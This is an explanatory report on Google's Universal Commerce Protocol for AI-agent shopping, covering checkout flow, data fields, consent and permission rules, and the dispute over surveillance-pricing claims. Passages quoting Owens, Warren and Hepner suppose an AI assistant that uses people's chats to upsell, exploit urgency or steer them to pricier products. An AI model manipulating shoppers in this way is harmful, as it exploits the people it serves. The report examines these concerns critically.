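# Pricing and search-visibility concerns about Google's Universal Commerce Protocol

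## Background: how a purchase on Google's protocol works

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for shopping through AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It defines the format of the messages that an agent and a shop's computers exchange when the agent searches for products, checks out and tracks the order. Google launched it on 11 January 2026, which according to Chain Store Age was the opening day of the National Retail Federation's annual conference in New York.

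Google developed the standard with Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other companies, and with Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. In its launch announcement, *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*, Google also claimed more than 20 endorsers, including Mastercard, Visa, Stripe, Best Buy and Zalando.

The main argument for a common standard is that it reduces the number of connections needed. Without one, every AI assistant needs its own connection to every shop, so fifty assistants and fifty retailers need 2,500 connections (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). With UCP, each shop publishes one description of itself, and each assistant needs one piece of software that can read them all.

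### What Google announced

Google presented UCP together with several of its own products, and the standard is easy to confuse with them. UCP is a specification, and its code is on the software-sharing site GitHub under a licence that lets anyone use it. Google shares governance of the standard with other companies. Rijo reports that in April 2026 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that oversees it.

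The checkout that shoppers see on Google is a Google product built on UCP. *Under the Hood*, Google's technical introduction (Handa and Gupta, 2026), calls this checkout the first "reference implementation" of UCP and describes the protocol as neutral between vendors. UCP's rules therefore apply to any company that uses it, while Google can set further rules for merchants who sell through its checkout.

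At launch, Google announced the checkout for its Gemini chatbot app and for AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search. In AI Mode, a shopper describes what they want in ordinary sentences and reads an AI-written answer that includes products. Rijo reports that Google extended the checkout to its standard search results in May 2026. Both AI Mode and the Gemini app draw on the Shopping Graph, a Google database with more than 50 billion product listings. Google refreshes over 2 billion of those listings every hour, according to *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, a conference speech by the company's chief executive (Pichai, 2026).

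Merchants manage the product data behind their Google listings and ads through a service called Merchant Center. They usually do this with a product feed, a structured file with a line for each product that gives its identifier, price, stock and other attributes. One attribute, native_commerce, controls the new checkout. In the sample feed in Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, one product is open to both checkout and the shopping cart, while another is open to the cart only. According to Google's help page for merchants, a listing without the attribute gets no "Buy" button, so a merchant has to opt in.

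On launch day, Google promised the button "soon", and only for eligible US retailers. The Keyword later reported that Etsy and Wayfair were the first to go live. Google already had a feature with a confusingly similar name, agentic checkout, in which its software visits the merchant's website and buys the item at the shopper's direction. UCP replaces that visit with a direct exchange of data between Google and the merchant's server.

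The remaining announcements are Google products outside the standard. Business Agent is a chatbot in Search that answers questions about a shop's products in the brand's voice. It went live the next day with retailers including Lowe's, Michael's, Poshmark and Reebok. Direct Offers is an advertising pilot in which merchants define discounts and Google's AI determines when to show them in AI Mode. Google also introduced dozens of new attributes that merchants can use to describe their products.

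OpenAI and Microsoft both announced checkout inside a chatbot before Google did. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. It let US users buy single items from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and ran on a different open standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI had built with the payments company Stripe. Microsoft followed with Copilot Checkout on 8 January 2026, three days before Google, and PayPal (2026) announced that it would handle the payments. Axios' *Microsoft turns Copilot chats into a checkout lane* (2026) warned that retailers risked losing their direct relationships with customers, a concern later raised about UCP as well. OpenAI has since retreated from Instant Checkout, saying in a statement that The Keyword quotes that the first version was too inflexible. It now lets merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrates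 on helping people find products.

### One purchase, step by step

Handa and Gupta demonstrate the protocol with a small flower shop that a developer can run on a laptop. A purchase involves two main parties. The platform is the company whose agent or interface the shopper uses, which is Google in AI Mode. The merchant, which the specification calls the "business", is the shop that sells the product.

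The merchant first publishes a profile, a plain-text file at a fixed address on its website, /.well-known/ucp, so that any agent can find it. The profile lists the functions the merchant has chosen to support, which the protocol calls capabilities. The flower shop's profile lists three: checkout, discounts and fulfillment (shipping and delivery). It also lists the accepted payment methods, including Google Pay and Shopify's Shop Pay, but not the shop's bouquets or their prices.

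Next, the merchant's server works out which capabilities it shares with the platform, which sends the address of its own profile with every request. The server compares the two profiles and keeps the capabilities listed in both. It then removes any extension whose parent is missing (discounts, for instance, extend checkout and can't be used without it), and repeats this step until no such extensions remain.

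The launch-day specification, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), includes two sample profiles. The merchant's profile lists checkout, fulfillment and discounts, and the platform's lists checkout, fulfillment and order updates. They share only checkout and fulfillment, so a shopper on that platform could buy from that merchant but could not enter a discount code. Although the merchant's server does the matching, a platform can therefore limit the functions available to shoppers by leaving some off its list. According to Universal Commerce Protocol's *Core Concepts*, later versions also require the two sides to share a version of each capability, and the merchant's server picks the newest one they share.

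When the shopper wants roses, the agent opens a checkout session, a temporary record of the purchase on the merchant's server. Its request contains the product identifier bouquet_roses, a quantity of one, the buyer's name and email address, and the currency, but no price. The merchant's server looks up the product and replies with a price of 3500. UCP expresses money in the currency's smallest unit, so this is 3,500 cents, or $35. The server also replaces the product title in the agent's request, "Red Rose", with the one in the merchant's records, "Bouquet of Red Roses".

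The agent then updates the session with the discount code 10OFF. The server accepts the code, takes off 10 percent, which is 350 cents, and returns a new total of 3150. The merchant's software, not the agent, decides whether the code is valid and how much it is worth. The reply also marks the discount as not automatic. In a later example, in Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*, a student discount is marked as automatic. The merchant applies it without a code because the platform has passed on the shopper's claim to be a student. The merchant must verify that claim before the sale can go through.

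The flower-shop demonstration stops before any money moves. For the rest of the purchase there is Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, a guide for merchants who connect to Google's checkout. Its example is a cart with $100 running shoes and a $25 T-shirt. When the shopper clicks "Buy now", Google sends the merchant the two product identifiers and the shopper's city, state and ZIP code, but no name or street address yet. The merchant's server replies with a full bill:

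| Line | Delivery to Sunnyvale | Delivery to Mountain View |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoes and T-shirt | $125.00 | $125.00 |
| Fees | $5.49 | $5.49 |
| Ground shipping | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Estimated tax | $10.50 | $11.20 |
| Total | $145.99 | $147.69 |

The second column shows the prices the merchant returns after the shopper changes the delivery address. Google sends the new address to the merchant, which recalculates shipping and tax.

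The AI agent may fill the cart and select an address, but the checkout specification then requires it to hand the session to a "trusted and deterministic" screen, an ordinary interface with fixed behaviour, where the shopper reviews and places the order. The exception is when the merchant and platform support an extension that provides cryptographic proof that the shopper authorized the purchase. In Google's version, the screen is Google's own, and Google's *Native checkout* states that the agent takes no part in this stage.

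When the shopper clicks "Pay with GPay", Google sends the merchant the buyer's full name, email address, phone number and delivery address, and the merchant returns the final bill. Google then sends a payment token, a coded stand-in for the card the shopper saved in Google Wallet, along with signals that help the merchant detect fraud. The merchant uses the token to charge the card through its own payment company. It then sends Google an order number and a link to the order on the merchant's site. The specification also requires the merchant to email the shopper a confirmation.

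For some sales, the shopper has to finish on the merchant's own checkout page. The merchant may need the shopper to choose a delivery window, for example, or may want extra verification for orders over $500. The merchant's server then returns a link, and the platform has to send the shopper to that page.

### Who sets the price and who chooses the products

The shop remains the merchant of record, the company legally responsible for the sale, including the charge, refunds and taxes. Google is an intermediary. According to Google's merchant FAQ, the shop is responsible for checking stock and rejecting addresses it cannot deliver to. The shop's own terms and conditions cover the sale.

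Under the current draft of the checkout specification, a platform must display every main line of the merchant's bill, in the merchant's order, and may not substitute its own total. Google therefore could not add a markup to the bill without breaking the standard it launched. If the lines do not add up, the platform must still show them unaltered, but it must not complete the purchase on its own authority.

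The merchant has far more freedom to vary the price. Its checkout software must be deterministic, so prices cannot vary at random, but it can still quote different prices to two shoppers with different histories, because those histories are different inputs. The draft recommends that the price at checkout match the one in the merchant's feed, but does not require it. Google advertised this flexibility. In his speech, Pichai described a shopper looking for a suitcase from the brand Monos. The merchant could offer a "new member" price on the spot, make returning customers special offers based on their past purchases, or suggest packing cubes at checkout. Loyalty discounts of this kind are familiar and often welcome, but they rely on the same ability as surveillance pricing, which is the use of data about a person to set the price or discount that person sees.

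Before a checkout session begins, Google's systems select a handful of products from the billions in the Shopping Graph and decide how to present them. The checkout rules do not govern these choices, although Google tells merchants that adopting its checkout does not affect their ranking. The choices matter greatly to shops' sales, and an industry has grown up around influencing them. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of making pages or products appear prominently in unpaid search results. It has traditionally made money for a shop when a searcher clicks through to the shop's website and buys there. Google's older checkout button still sends the shopper to that website to pay, but with the UCP button the whole sale can take place on Google.

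Consumer advocates worried that merchants, who set the price, would use personal data to charge some shoppers more. Search marketers worried that shops would lose visibility and visits if Google's AI chose the products and the sale took place on Google's own pages.

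## The January 2026 accusation of overcharging and Google's denial

The accusation that Google's shopping tools would make people pay more dates from the day of the launch, 11 January 2026. Lindsay Owens, head of the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy think tank in Washington, wrote on X that day that Google's plans for Search and Gemini included "personalized upselling", which she explained as "analyzing your chat data and using it to overcharge you". She told her readers to expect "the next phase of surveillance pricing".

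Owens's organization, Groundwork Collaborative, had previously investigated the grocery delivery company Instacart with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. According to Groundwork's *Statement From Groundwork’s Lindsay Owens on FTC’s Personalized Pricing Inquiry* (2026), the three groups found that Instacart's pricing experiments could charge some shoppers up to 23% more for the same item from the same store at the same time.

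### The posts and Google's reply

According to the news site Storyboard18, which summarizes a report by TechCrunch, Owens based her claims about Google on UCP's published roadmap and technical documentation, which mention upselling, and on a speech in which Pichai talked about new-member and loyalty prices. She did not identify a shopper who had paid more.

Her first post also named Lowe's, Michael's and Reebok as companies that had joined the pilot and would "swap data" with Google. Those three had signed up for the Business Agent chatbot, not the UCP checkout, so the accusation covered several of Google's announcements from the start. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 456,200 views of the post.

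In a second thread, Owens named the protocol in her accusation. She wrote that Google was building "an NSA for capitalism", a reference to the US electronic spying agency, and that UCP "could create the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze" by merging search histories, AI conversations and retailers' records. *Google denies that it will use Universal Commerce Protocol for “surveillance pricing”* (2026), an entry in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, condenses the thread into six steps. Google would profile shoppers through their purchase histories with retailers, get their consent to data sharing through one general button, and build consent to the sale of their data into the checkout. It would then personalize offers and price rises, use Direct Offers to make shoppers less sensitive to price, and gather more data through the shops' chatbots.

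The thread's most concrete example is about a coupon. The Blaze's *Google's new plan* (2026) quotes a passage in which Owens imagined an agent that recognizes a "high value" customer and shows them 30% off instead of 10%, without the shop having to offer everybody the same deal. In this example, some shoppers would miss a discount, but nobody's price would go up.

Google replied through its News from Google account on X and called the pricing claims inaccurate. It said it strictly prohibits merchants from showing a higher price on Google than on their own site. It described upselling as an ordinary retail practice in which shops present "additional premium product options", and said the user always chooses what to buy. It added that Direct Offers lets merchants offer a lower price or an extra such as free shipping and "cannot be used to raise prices".

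Google posted this reply at 23:14 UTC on 12 January, the day after Owens's first post. The time comes from the post's identification number, which X generates from the time of posting. It was early evening in New York and already 13 January in central Europe. Warren (2026), a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren later sent to Google, also dates the reply to 12 January, while PPC Land and Rijo date it to 13 January.

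A Google spokesperson separately told TechCrunch, according to Storyboard18, that Business Agent cannot change a retailer's prices based on an individual user's data. Business Agent is the chatbot that Lowe's, Michael's and Reebok had adopted. The statement does not rule out different prices for different shoppers in a UCP purchase, where the merchant's own server sets the price and Business Agent need not be involved.

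In *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for ‘Surveillance Pricing’ Laws*, a Google spokesperson also told Swant (2026) that the standard is meant only to make prices in AI search and chat match retailers' own listings. This description is narrow, since the protocol also handles discount codes and checkouts. It also fits poorly with Pichai's launch speech, which presented on-the-spot member prices as a benefit for merchants.

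Owens clarified her position in an exchange on X with Steven Liss, who had run advertising in AI search. She told him that, from her reading of UCP, the "proposed eventual capabilities" went further than the ordinary upselling he described. She was worried about what Google planned to build, while Google had responded by citing its existing rules. It was not possible to tell from either the rules or the roadmap whether later features would lead shoppers to pay more.

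### What "overcharge" could mean

Owens's word covers several different complaints. A shopper might pay more than someone else for the same item, or miss a discount that someone else received. An AI might recommend a more expensive item than the shopper needed. Companies might also share the personal data behind all of this without the shopper's real consent.

Google's firmest answer was the rule in its post that merchants may not show a higher price for an item on Google than on their own site. For example, a shop that sells headphones for $100 on its own site may not show them at $115 in AI Mode to a person whose chats suggest that they are in a hurry. If Google enforces the rule, it blocks the most direct form of what Owens described. But surveillance pricing means charging different people different prices, and the rule covers only differences between places of sale. Google did not say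 in the post what happens when a merchant's own site already shows different prices to different visitors.

Google's answer on discounts was much weaker. If the same shop gives one customer 30% off the headphones and another 10% off, the first pays $70 and the second $90. Neither price is above the $100 on the shop's site, and no offer has raised a price, so everything in Google's post remains true, but the second customer has paid $20 more for identical headphones. The spokesperson told Swant that Direct Offers provides discounts rather than different prices, but shoppers pay different prices when only some of them receive a discount.

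How much this matters depends partly on whether $100 is a genuine price. David Dayen, executive editor of the magazine The American Prospect (2026), argued that a discount means little if the company offering it also sets the original price. For example, a shop could list the headphones at $130 and give coupons to shoppers who would otherwise leave. Dayen had Google in mind as the price setter. Under the protocol, merchants set both the list price and the discount, but his objection applies equally to them. Merchants who inflate the list price do risk losing shoppers without a coupon, who see the higher price and may buy elsewhere.

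Google did not deny that its tools would recommend more expensive items. It defended the practice as normal and said that the user decides. Google was right that this differs from overcharging in the usual sense, because a shopper who comes for a $60 vacuum cleaner and buys a $120 one pays the same price for that model as anyone else. But Owens's complaint was about *personalized* upselling based on chat data. Google defined "upselling" in its reply but did not mention the chats.

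The reply on X did not mention consent either. Owens had objected to a line in the technical documentation about hiding the complexity of permissions from the consent screen. Google told TechCrunch that the line meant grouping actions such as creating, updating and cancelling an order into a single approval. This explains the wording, but it does not clarify which data move between Google and a shop.

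Swant similarly wrote that Google had addressed price setting but had not explained when AI systems use consumer data to decide who is eligible for an offer, which data they use, or how shoppers would learn of it.

### Doubters and supporters

Several people who knew the industry thought Owens had overstated the accusation. Megan Gray, a lawyer formerly at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, criticized what she called Google's history of weak ad disclosure. But she told Swant that the upselling tool in Gemini would not differ much from existing search advertising, and that it was too early to know whether Google was doing anything egregiously deceptive. She said retailers were upselling long before the internet, and "upselling is not the same thing as surveillance pricing".

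Owens conflated a recommendation with an overcharge in the first post, and Gray is right to distinguish them. That distinction is a weaker objection to the coupon example, where the product stays the same and the price differs.

Liss offered a commercial explanation for the interest in upselling. He argued that an AI answer recommending brand A leaves little room for a direct competitor's ad, because the ad would contradict the answer above it. An ad for an accessory or a better model from brand A avoids that conflict. He said this came from his experience of running millions of ads in AI search. On his account, Google and its merchants would have reason to prefer upselling even without finding out how much each shopper can afford. This does not show that upselling benefits shoppers, since an ad that fits the conversation can still persuade someone to buy more than they need.

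Lee Hepner, senior legal counsel at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, sided with Owens. He told Swant that AI shopping tools could erode the transparency and predictability that competitive markets need, and compared the result to pulling a slot machine lever instead of reading a price tag. He also saw a conflict of interest in Google's potential control over the buying screen, sellers' access to it and the advertising around it. He thought the tools could also hurt small shops if they helped large retailers vary or coordinate their prices.

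Hepner (2026) went further in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*, given before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 4 August 2026. He called UCP "a Gemini-powered ad service" and an open protocol "to facilitate surveillance pricing". This description merges the protocol with Direct Offers, Google's separate advertising pilot. For this passage, Hepner cites a newsletter by the anti-monopoly writer Matthew Stoller, not the protocol's specification.

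Hepner also testified that Google's existing ad tools let sellers aim ads at groups of people by estimated household income and vary the price offers in those ads. If so, shoppers could have reason to worry even if Gray is right that the new tools resemble ordinary search advertising.

Hepner also explained why he does not accept "it's only a discount" as a defence. If a seller presents $15 as the going price while other customers pay anything from $12 to $18, a buyer at $15 may believe everyone pays the same and has no way of checking. He would still allow many familiar price differences, such as publicly advertised discounts for students and older people, or loyalty rewards that every member can get on equal terms. His test is whether the shop announces the criteria and applies them consistently. The 30% coupon in Owens's example would fail that test.

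Owens did not present the danger as fully developed. Dayen reports that on *Organized Money*, the podcast he hosts with Stoller, she called Google's AI shopping tool crude and compared it to shopping online in Microsoft DOS, an early text-only operating system. She thought retailers might abandon Google if it took too large a cut or made them dependent on it.

### Senator Warren's letter

On 3 February 2026, Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Pichai that Google and its retail partners could exploit sensitive data and manipulate people "into spending more and paying higher prices". For example, she wrote, Google could use health or financial information that a person shares with Search or Gemini to persuade them to spend more. She feared that each user would be charged the most they were likely to pay. She also made a new claim, that communication between retailers' AI agents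 could lead to tacit collusion.

Warren asked Google to answer 12 questions by 17 February. Many were about data. She asked what data Google would give its retail partners and receive from them, whether it would combine Gemini chats with data from Search, Gmail and Maps, and whether the "user context" behind recommendations would include a person's location, health, finances or private messages. She also asked how Google would tell users that Gemini had suggested a product because of upselling goals or advertising incentives, how they could opt out, and how Google would treat products from retailers that do not use UCP.

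Two of her questions addressed gaps in Google's January reply. She asked how retailers would decide when to offer special discounts and loyalty rewards. She also asked whether Google or its partners would show people different prices based on their data and, if not, how Google would prevent its partners from doing so. Full answers would have settled much of the argument about discounts.

The letter contains one serious error. Warren wrote that Google "has admitted" that it will use sensitive data to help retailers sell people a more "premium" product, but the Google post she cites, from 12 January, only defines upselling and does not mention user data. Elsewhere she quotes a better source, a UCP roadmap entry about "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". The entry connects upselling with information about the user but does not define "user context". Warren evidently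 did not know what the phrase covered, because she asks in her sixth question whether it includes sensitive data, even though she had already written that Google admitted it would use such data.

Her staff repeated the claim the next day, without the footnote, in the press release *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google’s New AI Shopping Partnerships* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The claim also spread through the press. Android Authority's *US senator presses Google on Gemini's upcoming checkout tool potentially manipulating shoppers* (2026) printed the supposed admission almost next to the wording of Google's post without noting that the two don't match.

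Google does not appear to have answered Warren publicly, though it may have replied privately. eWeek's *Senator Seeks Answers on Google’s Role in AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) reported no response on 5 February, only two days after the letter. *Elizabeth Warren 'Pushing For Answers' After Google Turns Gemini Into An AI* (Gairola, 2026) reported that Warren repeated her charges on X on 9 February. Rijo's timeline of UCP, which runs to September 2026, includes Google's January post but neither Warren's letter nor a reply to her.

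Owens was still rebutting Google's January statement when she testified at the same August hearing as Hepner. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Lindsay Owens, Ph.D*, Owens (2026) argued that a rule set by a platform "whose paying customers are retailers" does not give consumers protection they can rely on. She made a better argument here than in her original posts, because she accepted that the rule exists and asked who has an interest in enforcing it.

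She also described a parent who asks Gemini about a child's fever and then tells it to order a thermometer and medicine. She said the assistant could detect the urgency and charge that parent more than other customers. But Gemini does not set the price in a UCP purchase. The parent would pay more only if the shop learned of the urgency and raised its price, or if Gemini steered the parent to a more expensive thermometer.

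In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to provide information on how they use personal data to set prices and workers' pay, according to Groundwork Collaborative. The nine include Target and Walmart, which helped develop UCP, but not Google.

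## What shopper data the protocol carries and what shoppers agree to

Owens and Warren both warned that Google and merchants would pool what they know about shoppers. UCP gives a merchant five ways to learn about the person who is shopping:

| Information | Contents | Who supplies it | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Location, language, reason for buying, membership claims | Platform | Should not identify the shopper |
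| Signals | IP address, browser | Platform | Must come from observation or a verifiable source |
| Attribution | Ad campaign, click identifier | Platform | Must not affect the merchant's reply |
| Buyer | Name, email address, phone number | Platform, or the merchant if the shopper has linked an account | Every item is optional |
| Linked account | A token that identifies the customer | Platform | The shopper must first log in and consent |

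All five are optional in the protocol, though a merchant can require some of them before it completes a sale. As is usual in internet standards, a company has to follow a "must" but can depart from a "should" if it has a good reason.

### Context, signals, attribution and buyer details

Context can carry the most personal detail. According to Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Capability*, it can include the shopper's country, region, postal code, language, currency and preferred payment methods, along with eligibility claims and a description of the shopper's intent. The platform fills these in and may infer the location from technical data in the shopper's request. Merchants use context to decide which products, language and currency to offer, but they can disregard it if it conflicts with better evidence, such as a logged-in account.

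The intent field is free text. The specification's examples are "looking for a gift under $50" and "need something durable for outdoor use". The rules for this field do not require the platform to show shoppers what it has written about them.

Eligibility claims are short codes for benefits a shopper claims to qualify for, such as org.school.student or com.example.loyalty_gold. A merchant must ignore codes it does not recognize. If it accepts a claim, it may offer members-only products or adjust its prices.

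Eligibility claims must not identify the shopper, but this is only a recommendation for context as a whole. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog* also suggests that a platform can start with coarse information and add detail as the session goes on.

Information can be sensitive without identifying anyone. From "Needs a bath seat by Friday for a parent who had a stroke," a merchant learns about an illness and a deadline. The same catalog request can also include the shopper's IP address and the token for a linked account, and a merchant that receives the token knows which customer is shopping for the bath seat.

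Warren asked what "user context" covers in the roadmap, which doesn't define the phrase. It may not refer to this field. If it does, user context includes location. Health and finances have no field of their own, but a platform could write about either in the intent field.

Signals help merchants block abuse and decide whether to trust a request. UCP defines two: the shopper's IP address and the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser. Companies can add others. A sample request in the April edition of the specification's overview, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), includes a risk score of 0.95. The platform must observe a signal directly or pass on a statement that the merchant can verify, and may not simply repeat what the shopper claims.

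A merchant can refuse to continue until it receives a particular signal, such as the shopper's IP address. The sample message in the August edition of the Universal Commerce Protocol reads "Buyer IP is required to proceed." Because signals may contain personal data, platforms should send only those relevant to the purchase, and merchants should not keep them longer than the transaction requires. The rules define the purpose of signals but do not explicitly forbid other uses, such as estimating where a shopper lives.

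The attribution field records how the shopper reached the merchant. The specification's example contains the name of a spring 2026 ad campaign, the source "google" and a gclid, the identifier Google attaches to an ad click. Online shops already receive these details in the web addresses of ad links, so the field gives merchants little new information.

Under the specification, a merchant's response must not depend on whether the attribution field is present. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover the field's contents, but charging shoppers more after certain ad clicks would be hard to reconcile with it. Click identifiers can count as personal data, and the specification makes platforms and merchants responsible for complying with the law where they operate.

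An optional extension called buyer_consent sends the shopper's consent choices to the merchant. Owens had objected that the checkout would include consent to the sale of data. The extension can send either a refusal or an agreement, so a shopper's protection depends on how the platform words the choice and which option it sets as the default.

The buyer field contains a first name, last name, email address and phone number. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference* allows a platform to send these details as early as the shopping cart stage, for "personalized estimates". In Google's documented checkout, they are not sent until the shopper clicks to pay. The reference also defines an optional payment account reference, a code that stays the same whether someone uses a physical card or pays from the same account through Apple Pay. A merchant could use that code to recognize a returning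 customer who has never logged in.

### From a conversation to a catalog request

Suppose a shopper tells a chatbot: "I had knee surgery in May and I'm supposed to walk every day. I live in California and want comfortable blue running shoes for everyday use, for no more than $150." A platform that searches a merchant's catalog through UCP could turn this into the sample request in the specification:

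| Part of the request | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Search query | blue running shoes |
| Context: country and region | US, CA |
| Context: intent | looking for comfortable everyday shoes |
| Filter: category | Footwear |
| Filter: maximum price | 15000, meaning $150 |

The sample contains no health information, but the platform could write "recovering from knee surgery, walks daily" under intent and the request would still be valid. It would arguably also follow the recommendation on identity, since many people in California have had knee surgery.

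The platform can send the shopper's budget to the merchant in two ways. It can set a price filter, which removes shoes that cost more than $150, like the slider on a shop's website. It can also mention the budget under intent, as in the specification's example of a gift under $50. Both are optional, so a platform that did not want to reveal the shopper's limit could request all blue running shoes and remove those over $150 itself. In the sample, the merchant finds 47 matches, and the one shown costs $120.

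UCP permits this request, but that doesn't show that Google sends it. Google already holds merchants' product data in its Shopping Graph, so AI Mode can find the shoes without searching the merchant's catalog. UCP also launched without catalog search, which was added in the April release, according to *UCP v2026-04-08 Spec Update* (Fisher, 2026), a post for the checking service UCPChecker. In Google's documented checkout, the first message to the merchant does not include the shopper's reason for wanting the products.

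### How a shopper links an account

A shopper can buy as a guest from merchants that allow it. Identity linking is for people who want the merchant to recognize them, for example to use a saved address or a loyalty benefit. It relies on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one company act in a person's account at another without learning the password. The August version of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability* describes the standard process:

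1. The platform looks up the merchant's login server and the permissions the merchant offers, which OAuth calls scopes.
2. The platform sends the shopper to that server with a list of the scopes it wants and a scrambled version of a one-time secret.
3. The shopper logs in with the merchant and agrees to the request on the merchant's consent screen.
4. The merchant's server returns a temporary code, and the platform checks that it came from the right server.
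5. The platform exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted the code could not use it without the secret.
6. The platform attaches the token to later requests, and the merchant uses it to identify the customer.

The platform does not have to send the merchant a profile of the shopper, because the merchant already has its own records and can use the token to find that shopper's.

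Scopes limit what the platform can do in the shopper's account, but not how the merchant uses the shopper's identity. Under the August rules, a merchant can apply saved addresses and member pricing to a linked shopper "regardless of which scopes were granted". Someone who links an account only to let an assistant track a parcel may also start to see personalized prices.

Linking also lets the merchant return a shopper's loyalty membership, saved payment methods and profile details to the platform. The merchant must first check that the shopper has logged in and that the platform has permission for the operation, and it should return only what the transaction needs.

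Merchants should also tell the platform when logging in would give the shopper extra benefits. The specification's sample message is "Sign in for member pricing and personalized results." The platform can choose whether to show it. Consent is voluntary, but a shopper who refuses may miss out on a discount.

### The dispute over the consent screen

Owens based her objection about consent on the January version of the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability*, which advised that "scope complexity should be hidden in the consent screen". She read this as a way to obtain broad consent to data sharing, a concern that Warren's letter raised more generally. Google said it meant grouping related actions into one approval.

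The full passage supports Google's explanation of that line. It goes on to recommend one general row on the screen, such as permission to "manage checkout sessions", instead of a row for each action. A table lists the actions: get, create, update, delete, cancel and complete a checkout session. The passage does not mention search histories, chats or the sale of data. Six separate approvals for one purchase would probably not help shoppers much, since many would click through them without reading.

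However, the group includes completing the checkout, which places the order. "Manage checkout sessions" is a vague way to describe permission to buy something. UCP's checkout rules reduce the risk, because the shopper normally has to place the order on an ordinary screen that the AI agent does not control.

The sentence just before the one Owens criticized gave her better grounds for complaint. It proposed asking users to authorize every scope that UCP might require, "regardless of whether the business supports them". Another rule let merchants grant the platform more permissions than it requested. Google explained how a screen should display a permission, but not why shoppers should grant permissions that their merchant could not use.

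The effect was small at first, since the January text defined only one scope, for checkout. It would have grown as UCP added functions, because a shopper linking an account with a simple shop would have had to approve all of them.

### How developers narrowed the permissions

Universal Commerce Protocol's *Announcements* (2026) lists four releases of the standard, dated 11 January, 23 January, 8 April and 25 August. The permission rules changed between the January and August versions, and UCP's GitHub repository records the changes. Developers propose edits there through pull requests, which others can review before the project accepts them.

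In pull request 265, *feat!: redesign identity linking with mechanism registry and capability-driven scopes*, the GitHub user amithanda proposed "least-privilege" scopes, which give a platform only the permissions it needs. The pull request had a serious bug that made checkout depend on identity linking, so shoppers could no longer buy as guests. Pull request 329 reversed the change, and Fisher lists the reversal as part of the April release.

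On 12 April, amithanda (2026) tried again with pull request 354, *feat!: identity linking OAuth 2.0 foundation with capability-driven scopes*, which kept guest checkout separate from account linking. Developers discussed how a shop could let anyone search its catalog but require a login for special products, or let guests track an order by its number but require a login to see past orders. amithanda eventually proposed that a merchant list only the scopes that require a login.

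The April edition, Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability* (2026), now uses this design. It probably did not on the day of the release, because pull request 354 is four days younger and its record mentions plans to add the change to the April version afterwards. The main differences are:

| Rule | January | April, as it now stands | August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions the platform requests | All that UCP could require | Only those the merchant lists and the platform supports and intends to use | Same as April |
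| Consent screen | Hide the complexity behind a general row | Group related permissions so that shoppers can understand them | Same as April |
| Cancelling access when the shopper unlinks on the platform | Platform should tell the merchant | Platform must tell the merchant | Same as April |
| Where the shopper logs in | With the merchant | With the merchant | With the merchant or through a login provider it trusts |

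The newer rules remove the worst feature of the January text by forbidding a platform from requesting more than the permissions it has worked out from the merchant's list. Merchants can also divide permissions more finely, for example by requiring a separate one to complete a checkout. The consent screen still groups permissions, but the recommended wording, "Allow [platform] to view your order history", is clearer about what the platform will see.

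In the description of pull request 354, amithanda explains the change by citing security, guest checkout and the different needs of retailers and wholesalers. The description mentions neither Owens nor Warren, and the timing does not prove that either of them caused the change. amithanda also describes identity linking as a working draft that had never been part of a stable release. If so, Owens was criticizing unfinished text, though Google had already launched the protocol publicly when she read it.

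The GitHub user igrigorik proposed in *feat!: delegated IdP, identity chaining, and capability-driven scope model* that shoppers log in once with a provider such as Google or Shop and reuse that login with other merchants. The August version makes linking faster by letting platforms do this without sending the shopper to each merchant's website. The login provider issues a single-use pass that is valid for one merchant and should expire within 60 seconds. The merchant exchanges the pass for its own access token and may create an account for the shopper automatically.

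This saves shoppers from repeated logins but also skips the merchant's own consent screen. The provider must not issue a pass for a merchant unless the shopper has authorized it to share their identity with that merchant. The platform should also let the shopper choose among the available providers and show which provider's identity it will share. These protections are reasonable, but how well they work will depend on the screens that providers and platforms design.

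### Google's consent screen and Google's own data

Google's instructions to merchants are less precise than the current specification. As of August 2026, Google's guide to identity linking still recommended a "single, bundled consent screen" instead of "granular technical toggles". Merchants that implement linking for Google must support two scopes, one for managing checkouts and another for reading order data. The guide's sample wording, "Allow Google to manage your checkout sessions", does not mention order data, so a merchant that copied it would request access to shoppers' orders without telling them.

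This illustrates Owens's concern better than the line she quoted in January. Permission to read order data is different from permission to manage a purchase, and a shopper might reasonably agree to only one. Google could fix this by adding a second line of text, and the specification already contains suitable wording.

The guide also recommends Google Streamlined Linking, an optional feature that lets shoppers link or create a merchant account with their Google profile without leaving Google's interface. Google tells merchants that this can increase the share of shoppers who complete the process. The merchant needs no linking page of its own, so shoppers see Google's screens during the process.

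UCP governs the messages between a platform and a merchant, not what Google does with Gemini chats and Search data inside its own systems. For example, Google could use a person's past searches to choose which running shoes to show in AI Mode, and the merchant would receive only an ordinary order. The identity-linking rules also do not specify whether Google may use a linked shopper's order data for later recommendations or ads. The specification's general privacy rule requires companies to handle sensitive data in line with the EU's data protection law and the payment card industry's security standard.

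Google already has the searches and Gemini conversations saved in people's accounts, and identity linking lets it obtain order records with the shopper's permission. Owens predicted that Google would combine them. Whether it may do so depends on its privacy terms, the shopper's account settings and the law, none of which UCP changes. The linking guide advises merchants to consult their own legal teams about privacy and consent.

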